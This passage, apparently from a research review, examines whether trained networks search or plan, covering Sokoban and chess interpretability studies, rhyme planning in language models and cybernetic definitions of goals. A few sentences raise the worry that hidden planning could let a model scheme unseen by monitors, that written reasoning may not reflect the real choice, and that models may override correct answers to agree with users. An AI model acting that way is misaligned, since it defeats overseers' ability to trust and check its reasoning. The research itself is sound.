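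A description can meet the weaker condition and still predict nothing, because one in which any state can follow any other simulates every program. Ours is much more informative. At the start of a round, each node is either unseen, waiting or finished with, so the five nodes have 3⁵ = 243 possible abstract states. From the state with B and C waiting, the description permits only two of these as the next state. It allows six complete runs from A, all of which reach E and none of which examines D before B, but it doesn't predict how long the search will take.

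### The case that search abstracts well

Jenner gave no argument for his remark about search, but we can build one from these examples. Its first premise is that search has few parts and that little information passes between them. The goal check receives a node's name and returns yes or no, and the rest of the program doesn't depend on how it reached the answer. *Research agenda* gives the larger example of a network that plays chess by a learned version of tree search. We could describe the network as having one submodule that plays out possible continuations and another that estimates the value of positions. This description omits most of what the network does, including which moves it will play, but still captures something important about how it chooses them.

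A second premise is that each part can be changed without changing the others. We can make the program search for D by changing one stored letter. We can turn breadth-first search into depth-first search by changing which end of the list it takes nodes from. If we replace the table of links with the legal moves of a puzzle, the same loop will search for a solution. If networks contain searches like this, researchers might redirect them by changing only the goal.

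The description should also let us predict behaviour on new problems. On an unfamiliar graph, breadth-first search will find E if any path leads there, and the path it finds will have as few links as possible. If there is no path, the program will examine every node it can reach and stop when the list is empty. We wouldn't know any of this from the program's past answers alone.

Wentworth offers a more general reason for optimism. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he distinguishes mathematical abstractions, such as agency and information, from physical ones, such as water bottles and sunglasses. Defining a water bottle may require a lot of data about our particular world. A mathematical abstraction should be easier to define, because once we have a theory of abstraction, "the rest is just math". Search looks like a mathematical abstraction, since the same loop can run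 on graphs, chess positions or routes to the shops.

However, Wentworth was talking about agency, not search, and his remark is a forecast. He said researchers didn't seem to be finding clean definitions very quickly, and he expected that they would have to work out intelligence, agency, optimisation and world models more or less together, as Newton did with force, mass and acceleration. In the same interview, he said researchers lack even the right language for modularity. They measure how densely parts connect, but they want to measure the flow of information between subsystems. The premise about few parts and narrow interfaces relies on that missing concept.

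### Hard cases

A program can run one loop as often as it needs to, but a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't do this within a single pass because it sends information through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. To run our five rounds, it might need five groups of layers, each with its own goal check. We could still map the state after each group to "nodes waiting, nodes seen", so the description would simulate the network. But we would have to replace five goal checks instead of one, unless they all read the goal from the same place. The description would also mislead us about longer problems, because the network would run out of layers. Language models can partly escape this limit by writing intermediate text that later passes read. Millidge regards this chain of thought as a basic form of direct optimisation.

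Pruning can also make it unclear whether a program is searching. Suppose a learned rule ranks the neighbours of each node and discards all but the best. At A it keeps C, and at C it keeps E. The goal check still runs, but the learned rule has made every choice. If the rule were slightly weaker and kept two or three neighbours, we would probably still call the program a search. Demski describes a similar continuum from selection to control. As evaluation takes more resources, a process can test fewer options, until it has to commit to one without testing it. There is no obvious boundary, but we could measure how often the program's choices change when we replace its evaluator. If they almost never change, there is little point in calling it a search.

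Some search processes have no separate evaluator. A maze program might generate only moves that take it closer to the exit, so it evaluates moves as it generates them. Rubi Hudson's *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) points out that different search steps can also be equivalent. For example, merging two options into one is the same as modifying one and eliminating the other, so two observers could divide the same run into different parts and both be right. In such cases, we may have to treat generation and evaluation as a single part, which leaves fewer parts to swap and less to say about the mechanism.

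Candidates need not be complete solutions either. A binary search for a number from 1 to 1,024 starts with the whole range and discards half of what remains in each round, leaving one number after ten rounds. Until then, its candidates are ranges, and it may never evaluate a particular number as an answer. The four-part description still fits, but anyone looking inside the program for a list of possible numbers would miss the search.

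Gradient descent is a difficult case because it has only one candidate at a time. To minimise (*x* − 3)², starting from 0 and moving each time by a quarter of the slope, it goes to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625. It never works out a score or compares two options. It uses the slope to find the next point, so it generates and evaluates in a single operation. Hubinger and colleagues count this as search, but Kees Dupuis and Janus's *Searching for Search* (2022) lists it among the processes that people disagree about. I would not rely much on this case, since it fits the four-part description only if always keeping the newest candidate counts as a selection rule.

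A simple thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. Hudson notes that we could describe this as a search over two options, "up" and "down". A more elaborate thermostat might really work that way, by predicting the room's temperature with the heating on and with it off, then choosing whichever is closer to 20. The two thermostats might flip the switch at the same moments, but only in the elaborate one could we change the prediction for "on" and see the choice change. In the simple one, nothing inside corresponds to the supposed candidates, so the description fails when we intervene. Hudson replies that if search is important to identify, so is a control process that imitates it, which is a good reason to study controllers but not to call them searches.

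The argument therefore works best for systems that run a loop with a separate evaluator. It gradually weakens as the parts merge or lose their influence on the outcome.

### What learned search might look like

Programmers divide a search into parts because it helps them write and check the code. That reason doesn't apply to gradient descent, so a network may have learned something much less tidy, or may not have learned to search at all.

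Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when training might favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit cuts the space of possibilities in half. Suppose an environment has *N* kinds of problem, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can supply *P* bits in total. It costs *c*(*x*) bits of training to produce a network that can do *x* bits of search when it runs. Training divides whatever is left among the *N* problems, so the total for each problem is

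(*P* − *c*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

If *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits of training, the network can have at most 20 bits of search. With ten kinds of problem, training does better to use no search and give each kind 100 bits of tuning. With a hundred kinds, search does better, because it provides 20 bits for each kind and tuning provides only 10. The two are equal at fifty kinds. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but it explains why they expect search in varied environments. They also expect training to favour short descriptions, and a general method for solving mazes can be much shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze.

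Search has a short description but takes longer to run, because the network has to repeat the work for each problem. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage it. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that training will usually find shortcuts instead. He makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomised mazes, where search takes little or no extra time and its simplicity could be decisive. He also doubts the comparison with human evolution, in which a small genome had to specify a brain, because networks have far more weights than they need and so face no comparable bottleneck.

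Even a network that searches may not do it in a textbook way. Kees Dupuis and Janus note that a search must reduce a large space of possibilities to one, and consider how a network might do this without listing them. It could compress the space first. Chess masters remember positions from real games better than novices do because they recognise familiar groups of pieces, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A network with similar concepts might consider candidates that look nothing like individual board positions. The more it compresses them, the harder they may be for us to recognise.

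A network could also search through constraints. A chess player who notices a threat knows that any good plan must deal with it, and can rule out many moves without considering each one. Someone planning a long trip will probably have to book a flight and get to the airport, wherever they are going. A network that works like this might represent threats, bottlenecks and smaller problems, and contain no complete plan until the end of the search.

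Transformers don't have enough compute to list and evaluate large numbers of states, and they must learn a routine separately in each layer that uses it. They also seem to arrive at possible answers in early layers and refine them later. Kees Dupuis and Janus suggest that a transformer might alternate between using a tentative answer to find constraints and using those constraints to improve the answer. They present this as speculation and accept that transformers might just use a large collection of heuristics that nobody would call search.

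This makes negative results hard to interpret. If a probe finds no candidate moves in a chess network, the network may not represent any, or it may represent them in a form that the probe can't detect. Positive results can also be misleading, because a probe that seems to detect whether the king is safe may be responding to the number of pieces on the board.

Hudson tried to write a definition broad enough for all these possibilities. Under his definition, a search starts with a set of actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly uses that set and its other information to produce a new one, and finishes by choosing an action. He concluded that this was too broad to help find search in a network. He also expected that many of the processes it covers would have no consistent objective, in which case finding such a process might not reveal what the system was trying to achieve.

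He suggests looking for smaller steps instead, such as generating, evaluating, comparing, modifying or eliminating options. They are easier to define, and he thinks finding them would be strong evidence of search. For some of these steps, that seems too strong a conclusion. An image classifier also eliminates possibilities layer by layer until one label remains, and Kees Dupuis and Janus use it as an example of what people don't mean by internal search. More convincing evidence would be that a network represents several alternatives and scores them, and that changing a score changes its choice.

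## Evidence of search inside trained networks

Some of the clearest evidence of search inside trained networks comes from a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible. Researchers have also found representations of later moves in a chess network and of later words in several language models. This is evidence of planning ahead, which means that something about the future affects what the system does now. Search also requires comparing possible futures, and there is less evidence of that.

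### Plans in a Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no planning routine. It sees an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and all three layers run three times before each move. Earlier researchers had found that networks of this design solve more levels when given extra time before acting. This suggests planning, though a complicated set of learned rules might produce the same improvement.

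Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To find the sequences, they trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, and with just 160 adjustable weights, it could do little computation of its own. The probes still did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

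The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a longer route replaces one that runs into an obstacle, or a box's route changes to a different target. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the fifteen extra rounds of computation. They compare the process to bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem towards the middle.

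They then changed the plans by editing the network's activations. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they marked the short route "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one. When the agent had to walk one of the routes, it took the long one in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of trials, depending on the layer they edited. When it had to push a box, the edits worked in 56.2 to 80.6 per cent of trials. Edits based on random probes worked in at most 34 per cent.

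This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the decoded plan improved. A route might disappear from the plan because something in the network detected that it was blocked, or because an unrelated rule overwrote it.

### How routes grow, die and compete

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how this happens in the weights of a similar network. They could read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers corresponding to the board, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will get pushed to the right. Because the plan can be read this directly, the abstraction map can do very little of the computation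 credited to the network.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover up to about fifty. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

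The network generates routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way all over the board. One set puts the first arrows next to boxes and targets. Others, the plan extension kernels, copy an arrow to the next square, forwards or backwards. Kernels that turn a corner are weaker than those that continue straight, so straight routes tend to grow first. Targets, boxes and walls contribute negative numbers, which stop a route from growing past them.

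The same kernels also spread negative values, which lets the network abandon a route. In one 20-by-20 level, a route grows backwards from the target to a junction, continues straight up, turns right and hits a wall. A negative value then spreads back from the wall towards the junction. As the failed route weakens, another grows from the junction and meets the route coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same edit stopped the network from erasing the neighbouring part of a route in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels.

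One such use is to choose between routes. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a channel with a small advantage soon eliminates the other. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and the slightly stronger one took over within a couple of steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

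This network therefore represents alternatives, gives each a strength, and keeps the stronger one. It has a generator, a selection rule and a way of stopping, but no separate evaluator. The numbers that store a route also measure how promising it is, and the kernels that extend a route also erase it. We couldn't replace its criterion with another, as we could replace the goal check in breadth-first search.

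The network's criterion is harder to identify. During training the network lost 0.1 points for every step, so it should prefer short solutions, and it usually does. But the strength of a route doesn't depend on its length. The network normally chooses short routes because they reach the target first. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

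They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser with a learned value function that differs, harmlessly, from the training reward. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a mesa-optimiser to represent its objective explicitly. The network explicitly represents the strengths of the routes, but its preference for short routes exists only in the timing of the process. The evidence for search is therefore stronger than the evidence for a represented objective.

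### The limit on plan length

The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, and its plans fade after 10 to 15 squares. It can solve a zigzag level on a 15-by-15 board but fails on anything larger. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain its memory by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and a version of the backtracking level on a 40-by-40 board. Their main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports the successes at 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.

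A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the factor matters so much. If a route keeps 80 per cent of its strength with each new square, it has under 4 per cent left after fifteen squares. A factor of 1.2 raises the share it keeps each time to 96 per cent, leaving 54 per cent after fifteen squares. A factor of 1.4 raises that share to 112 per cent, so routes get stronger as they grow and bad ones are hard to get rid of.

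The repair is some of the best evidence for this account of the network, because the account indicated which weights to change and what the change would do on boards far larger than any in training. Four other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, developed the same main parts. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied most closely, competition between directions appeared within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

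The researchers can't yet explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses. The network's design also suits the task unusually well. Its memory is laid out like the board and its layers run repeatedly, so it can reuse one rule for every square and every pass. A network without these features might learn something quite different.

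### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a tree search. With the tree search removed, the network processes each position in a single pass through 15 layers and outputs a probability for every legal move. It still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what it stores at each square.

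They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered the strong network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran the strong network on the changed position and copied its activations, one square at a time, into the run on the original. In layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's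 destination and the square they had changed, had an average effect of only 0.55.

They also found how some of this information travels. Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, which here are squares. One head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to below 18 per cent. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook can move between. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the relevant ones from carrying information away from the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random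 weights.

All this shows that the network represents a future move and that its choice depends on what the move would do, but not that the network compares that line of play with another. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test for such a comparison, which they describe as "what one might call *search*".

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares different lines of play. The test used 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two promising first moves a probability of about a half. Changing the activations for the third move of one line often raised the probability of the first move of the other, so the choice between the two moves seems to depend on where each would lead. Some of the effect is automatic, because probabilities add up to 1 and lowering one must raise others. Still, the result is roughly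 what we would expect if the network scored both lines and favoured the one with the higher score. We don't know whether it would come up with a third line if both failed.

Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, although his probes identified the seventh with low accuracy. The effects depended heavily on how the moves were arranged. They were strong when the opponent replied on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere, but weak when the player's next move went to the square of the opponent's reply. Any proper search in chess has to account for the opponent's moves. Probes could identify these moves, but changing the activations on their squares had little effect unless those squares were also destinations of the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's replies in these puzzles may simply be obvious.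 Cruz could not tell whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Right answers that the network discards

Understanding the network's look-ahead may not be enough to predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out a preferred move after every layer of the same chess network by switching off what the later layers add. In many puzzles, the move read out after a middle or late layer was the winning one, but the full network played something else. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

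The look-ahead still works in forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination matters in the same layers, and cutting the same single connection lowers the odds of the correct move. A probe can read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The network's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the network's preferred move in 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles.

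The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quieter one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play. They calculated a change in the activations that would make the network less likely to choose moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and added it near the end of the network. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

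On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. Together these figures imply that the network had forgotten roughly 450 of the 10,000. The change therefore did more than uncover answers the network had already found. It may have made the network favour risky moves in general, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. A preference for safe moves probably explains part of the forgetting, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect cleanly.

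The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause. The network learns to imitate the results of Leela's tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the right move. On puzzles the network already solves, the full engine does better with the final layer's policy than with the previous layer's. Caution presumably serves the network well in most games but is wrong in these positions.

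This weakens one of the main arguments for describing a network as a search. Breadth-first search returns whatever node passes its goal check, so anyone who knows the procedure can predict the output. In Leela's network, the look-ahead is only one influence on the move. Two positions could have the same look-ahead result and still lead to different moves because one sacrifice looks more dangerous. A description that left out the preference for safety would fail the consistency condition at the last step. Adding that preference, and perhaps others, would make the description longer and less like a search.

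We can still use the look-ahead description to predict correctly which connection to cut to make a move less likely, even in forgotten puzzles, but we can't use it to predict that the move will rank first. For the same reason, a wrong answer is weak evidence that a network does no search.

### Planned words in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Knowing the last word of a line before writing the first may help it finish a rhyme well. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count this as planning only if the model has an internal representation of the later word that both causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words before it so that it fits (backward planning). A model completing a sentence about the capital of Texas might represent "Austin" before it writes "is". But it would probably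 write "is" anyway, so this would not be backward planning.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a next line ending in "rabbit". They found a representation of the planned rhyme, and altering this representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. This result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

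Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, at sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They began with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. In the largest model, features (directions in its activations with a recognisable meaning) for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. When a model got the article wrong, making these features five times stronger often corrected it. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common and needs less support from such features.

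This is planning one word ahead. In rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models produced a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it in advance, but they seldom used it to choose the other words in the line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined rhyming couplets written by three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Given a first line that ends in "fright", a model might end the second in "night". In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyming word much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the next token. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme. The second line then switched to the new rhyme in only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B. It switched 63 per cent of the time at the best layer, but with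 only five pairs of prompts, the plausible range is 48 to 78 per cent. Five attention heads could account for about 90 per cent of this effect.

In the other models, the swap had almost no effect at the line break but a large effect at the word "fright". These models apparently attended back to that word when producing a rhyme. The probe had found information at the line break that the models did not use there, much as in Arghal and colleagues' experiments on grids.

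*What's the plan?* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion, and reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It also requires both forward and backward planning, but it counts representations of any property of the later word. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about what a plan has to contain. A model that represents the sound "-ight" has some information about how the line must end, even if it doesn't yet represent the word "night".

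None of these definitions requires the model to consider more than one word. A model could settle on "night" straight away, write a line that leads to it, and pass every test for planning. It would be evidence of search if "night" and "light" were both active before the line began, with some measure of how well each would work, and if changing this measure changed the ending. So far, the rhyming experiments are better evidence about whether language models aim for a particular word than about how they choose it.

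### Heuristics that look like algorithms

Tasks that seem to need an algorithm can also mislead researchers. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method. For example, if a network were adding 68 and 87, one part might favour answers between 150 and 160, and another might favour answers that end in 5. Together they would pick out 155 without either part adding the numbers.

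Path-finding raises a similar problem, because some path-finding tasks can be solved without comparing routes. Jenner and colleagues cite Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), who found an interpretable reasoning algorithm in a small transformer that had learned to find paths in trees. A tree is a branching graph in which every node except the root has exactly one parent, so a program can follow the parents from the goal back to the root without making any choices, even if the path has many steps. A graph with several routes to each node or a board with dead ends is a better test of search.

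A collection of heuristics is likely to fail on unfamiliar combinations, even small ones, whereas a search should handle those and fail when it runs out of time, memory or signal strength. The Sokoban network fits the description of a search well. It uses the same extension rules on every square, and its plans fade gradually with distance unless researchers strengthen the weights.

The chess network is somewhere in between. Its knight, bishop and rook heads are general, and Cruz found that one head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs early or late in a line. But the network also has some parts that matter mostly for checkmates and others that matter mostly when there is no checkmate. In one puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues saw the preferred move change from a greedy capture in the early layers to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the winning sacrifice.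 Each stage resembled a familiar rule of thumb. When moves were read from each layer, their playing strength rose most sharply over the last few layers. This is consistent with look-ahead making a difference late in the network, but nobody has measured how much of the network's strength depends on it.

The two explanations also overlap. The Sokoban network's preference for straight lines is a heuristic that guides a search, as AlphaGo's learned rules do. Finding heuristics in a network therefore doesn't rule out a search. Stronger evidence against search would be that the heuristics still worked just as well with the comparison between candidates disabled.

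### Search written out in text

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. *What's the plan?* calls planning explicit when the plan is part of the output, and implicit when it is only in the activations. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but writing out intermediate steps lets it continue a search for as many rounds as it has room to record.

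A model asked for a route from A to E in the five-node graph from the previous section might write that B leads only to D, that D is a dead end, and that C leads to E. We can then read the candidates, the checks, the choice and the stopping point from its text, without training a probe. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, sometimes corrects a mistake partway through its reasoning. Bush and colleagues compare this with the way their Sokoban network revises its plans.

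A model that writes out candidates hasn't necessarily searched among them. It might have settled on C at the start and written the rest to lead up to it. This is a reasonable worry because the work on rhymes and articles shows that a model's representation of a later word can shape the text before it. Hanna and Ameisen also worry that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors it.

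To test whether the model's written reasoning affects its answer, we could change "C leads to E" to "C is a dead end" and let the model continue. If its answer still goes through C, the written step may have had no influence, or the model may have looked at the graph again and noticed the error. It would be cleaner to edit a judgement that the prompt doesn't settle, such as which of two essay plans is more promising. A model that chooses by comparing its written judgements should then switch plans.

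Even a genuine written search might not determine the answer. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of language models in which a middle layer contains the right answer and later layers replace it, because of false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. A model could likewise find the right route in its written working and then give a different one, although anyone who read the working could see that error.

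Reasoning systems may also search over whole chains of thought. Sandmann and colleagues cite François Chollet's view that the language model guides this search, much as Leela's network guides a tree search. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of chains that reached correct answers. In Millidge's terms, training amortises the results of a direct search. A chain that tries two options and rejects one could therefore be a search happening now, or a learned imitation of searches that worked in training. The two might read the same, so we would have to edit the options to tell them apart.

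A model's written reasoning can be classed as either behaviour or mechanism. If the reasoning counts as output, two models that give the same answers after different reasoning behave differently, and a behavioural definition could classify only one of them as searching. If only the final answer counts as output, the reasoning is part of the mechanism, even though anyone can read it.

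## Goal-directedness as a pattern in behaviour

Researchers had to look inside the Sokoban and chess networks to find out whether they search. A behavioural definition of goal-directedness would let them assess a system without looking inside it, but the definition has to specify which pattern of behaviour counts. Under a common definition, a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points, even when something gets in its way.

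### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that was central to the founding of cybernetics, a new field studying complex systems. The essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), proposed studying objects through their outputs and how those outputs relate to their inputs, leaving out internal structure.

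In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as aiming at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else in space or time. They admit that this is vague and rely on examples. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's movement has no final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random. A torpedo that homes in on its target, however, is purposeful in itself.

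Unlike the gun, the torpedo has negative feedback, which means that signals from the goal correct its course according to how far off it is. Feedback doesn't guarantee success, because a machine that corrects too strongly will swing further each time and miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with cerebellar disease, who spill a glass of water while bringing it to their mouths. Prediction can help with moving targets. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, while an amoeba heads for where a source is now.

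Philosophers including Braithwaite (1953) and Nagel (1961) developed similar accounts of goal-directedness, which Tugby (2024) summarises in two conditions in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates when something would otherwise stop it from achieving the outcome. A falcon meets both conditions because it flies towards its prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight if the prey moves. On these accounts, a system's goal depends on how the system is organised now, regardless of its history or its designer's intentions. A weapon could therefore have the goal of killing bystanders even if its designer did not intend this.

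### A marble, a thermostat and a bottle cap

Few people would say that a marble rolling down the side of a bowl has a goal, but its behaviour is plastic, because it ends up at the bottom wherever on the side it is released. Its behaviour also seems persistent, because the marble still ends up there if we flick it on the way down.

Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble because it is passive, meaning that its energy comes from whoever lifted it. But they also class soaring flight as passive, since the air supplies the energy, even though a soaring falcon may be hunting. The energy test also depends on more than the marble's path, because a second marble that followed exactly the same path but was driven by a hidden motor would count as active.

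It is hard to explain why a simple thermostat makes compensating changes and the marble does not. The marble returns just by rolling downhill from wherever it is, but the thermostat also follows one rule all the time. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the heating stays on for longer. The thermostat isn't a clear case of active behaviour either, unless we treat the boiler as part of it.

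Hubinger and colleagues used the bottle cap to show that an optimiser must search, but the example comes from an earlier argument about behaviour in Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. Filan considers the proposal that a system optimises something to the extent that there is more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. By that test, the cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimises his bank balance, since he couldn't earn money without it. He rejects both conclusions.

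The test can also exclude a system that is in control, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a second thermostat is set to take over as soon as the first one breaks. The room would be just as warm without the first thermostat, even though the first thermostat is controlling the temperature.

Defining goal-directedness by feedback handles these cases better. The cap's behaviour doesn't depend on where the water is. The liver responds to the blood, as a commenter on Filan's post noted, but has no information about the bank balance. The first thermostat responds to the room's temperature whether or not it has a backup.

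### Small targets and wide basins

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) generalises the cybernetic idea. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly moves it a little way down the slope of (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still ends up at about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. For the program as Flint wrote it, the basin is smaller than he claims, which is every number the computer can represent. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, a guess of 0 makes the program stop immediately,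 and a guess of 100 sends later guesses towards infinity.

The bottle cap does not count as an optimising system because its target set is no smaller than its basin. Water inside the bottle stays inside, but a drop outside has no tendency to return. The thermostat does count if we consider it together with the room and the boiler, as Flint recommends. He studies the whole system and doesn't assume that one part does the optimising, so he thinks asking whether the liver is an optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

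The marble also passes, but Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley will still reach the bottom after a push, but not if a barrier blocks the slope. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. The ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone, so they form a stronger optimising system.

Flint distinguishes optimisation from goal-directedness. A tree continues to grow towards its full size after losing a branch or even its trunk, so he counts it as an optimising system, but not as a goal-directed agent. One difference is that we can't easily divide the tree into a part that optimises and a part that is acted on, the way we can separate the robot from the ball. It is also much harder to give the tree a new target. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball somewhere else,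 while changing the shape of the tree's leaves would require changing the DNA in every cell.

The definition leaves open who chooses the target set. Flint says that moving billiard balls are not an optimising system, because if we shift one of them, they come to rest in a different arrangement. But if a configuration includes the balls' speeds, the configurations in which all the balls are at rest are a tiny fraction of the total, and the table reaches one of them however often we interfere. To exclude this case, we would have to explain why "all the balls at rest" is not a suitable target. *Defining optimization* describes a related worry that most definitions of optimisation would include simple attractors like the bottom of a bowl, even though people are interested in optimisation because it is in some way surprising or impressive.

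### Goals that are never reached

Flint's definition covers only systems that reach their goals, or at least tend to. Braithwaite's has the same restriction, and critics soon objected to it. We can learn from successful trials that a kind of system has a goal, but many systems, such as the machine that always overshoots, pursue goals they never reach.

Tugby discusses an example from Israel Scheffler (1963), in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse appears. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also that of catching a bird. Considering what the cat would do if a mouse came out doesn't reliably identify its goal, because its owner might offer it salmon at that moment. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. We could add that nothing must get in the way, but unless we can list every possible obstacle, this only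 means that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

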